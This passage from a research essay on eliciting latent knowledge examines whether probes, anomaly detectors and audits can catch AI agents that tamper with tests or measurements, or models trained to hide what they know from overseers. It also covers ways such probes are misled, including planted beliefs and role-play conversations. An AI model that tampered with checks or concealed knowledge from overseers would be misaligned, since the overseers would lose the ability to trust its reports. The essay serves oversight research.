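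The study looks for such changes by having a language model read the finished program and by running a separate audit that detects whether the test files changed during the run. A rewritten test might leave no trace in the finished program, but the audit would still find it. If software outside the agent's control can record these changes, an untampered source of evidence does exist, and using it is much simpler than interpreting a model's internal states.

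When an outsider tampers with the measurements, the detector still has to determine whether the camera shows what is really in the room. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, does not specify who hacks the camera. In the vault dataset, either the protector's code or the robber's can cause a false measurement, and the correct label depends only on whether the diamond is there. Whoever caused the error, the hidden fact can be the same, and so can the misleading reading.

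Failed tampering can leave evidence, for instance when one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty pedestal. If only the agent ever tampers, such evidence is a good reason to distrust its result. The evidence is a weaker clue if thieves tamper too, because the same signs may appear when the agent has successfully defended the cameras and the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that an approach based on this clue cannot distinguish the two situations. An operator who detects tampering by an outsider also has fewer options, because training can discourage the agent from tampering but not the thief.

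### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied a closely related problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They then trained detectors on the models' internal activations from easy questions with correct answers, and tested whether the detectors could detect when a model switched to the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names.

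The table gives the AUROC averaged over detectors, followed by the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Detection was excellent in arithmetic and often close to guessing elsewhere. The figures in brackets are also optimistic for practical use, because an operator needs the true answers to find out which detector is best. (The population task had an unintended difficulty, as the mix of correct answers changed drastically between the easy and hard questions, yet the detectors coped with it on Mistral.)

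An earlier version of the test used only one name for each kind of behaviour, which let detectors succeed by recognizing the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, most tasks became harder. If all the clean footage came from one building, a detector for tampered cameras could likewise succeed by recognizing the building.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting true answers from a model when people can't label the hard cases. Some methods use no labels, and others learn from easy labelled questions. In one test, the task was to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the researchers added a statement that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. These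 methods seem to have extracted the character's opinion instead of the truth, much as a human simulator would.

In another test, the methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on simple, unrelated labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. This is discouraging for overseers who have plenty of clean cases and hardly any known attacks. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such methods can fail without anyone noticing, because the people who need them most have no true answers to test them against.

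These methods also depend on the model already having the relevant concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. A method that searched for consistent labels without human help did no better than chance, because the model did not associate a poem's quality with mentions of the sun.

Researchers are also making the tests harder. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to hide what they know only when the overseer seems not to know the answer, and to resist attempts to extract it. The strongest model resists extraction much better than earlier test models without losing its knowledge. A method that succeeds on the earlier models may therefore work less well on a model that conceals what it knows.

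### When the model has been fooled too

The vault argument depends on the predictor having information that the video leaves out. The predictor receives the plan, so it can work out that the plan will disable the camera. By contrast, an agent that reads a forged invoice hasn't been told about the forgery and doesn't have to predict what the thief will do. Suppose that 1 invoice in 1,000 is forged and that the forgeries look identical to genuine invoices. A well-calibrated agent would be 99.9% confident in the account number on every invoice, including the forged ones. A perfect readout of its internal states would show the same confidence for both kinds.

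Friedl and colleagues make a distinction that helps here. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer given the agent's beliefs:

P(answer | evidence) ≥ P(any other answer | evidence)

Both probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. The two standards coincide for a sufficiently capable agent only if it has enough information to guess correctly. In one of their examples, a wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". An agent that learns of the fault can ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If the agent never learned of the fault and the other readings gave no hint of it, its honest answer could be "no wind", and solving ELK would only get it to report that mistaken belief.

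Experiments with planted false beliefs suggest when internal states could still help. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model false facts through persuasive prompts or by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents. The model abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged and represented them differently from genuine knowledge. After training on the documents, false beliefs often resembled genuine knowledge in both the model's behaviour and its internal states. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

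A probe is therefore most likely to detect a falsehood that conflicts with something the model has already learned. Some of the planted claims were about events after the model's original training, so they didn't conflict with anything it had learned, and the model tended to favour the false version even before anyone planted it. The same is probably true of a false bank account number for a supplier, because the model is unlikely to have learned the real one.

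The text a model reads can also change what a probe detects. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed conversations in which an AI made strange claims, such as being a god. After this, true answers to questions about the subject of the conversation registered as false, and false ones as true. Answers about basic science mostly registered as they had before.

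The reversal happened even when another model had written the conversation, although a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests, without necessarily being persuaded. The problem for an overseer is similar either way, because the same document can influence both the agent's action and the probe meant to check it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. If so, a competent forgery could mislead a probe because it is both coherent and likely.

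Internal evidence looks more promising when the false text clashes with what the model expected. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 models while they were still writing it. Every model then assigned lower probabilities to the words in the text, but almost none reported that anyone had interfered. Models that mentioned the oddity usually attributed it to something innocent, such as a typing error. An overseer who measured those probabilities could therefore have detected a problem that the models' answers did not reveal.

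The models could compare the altered words with the text they had been writing. Similarly, if an agent had seen a supplier's real account number before paying a forged invoice, its internal states might reflect the change. But an operator who still has that number can check the invoice against it with an ordinary program instead of a probe.
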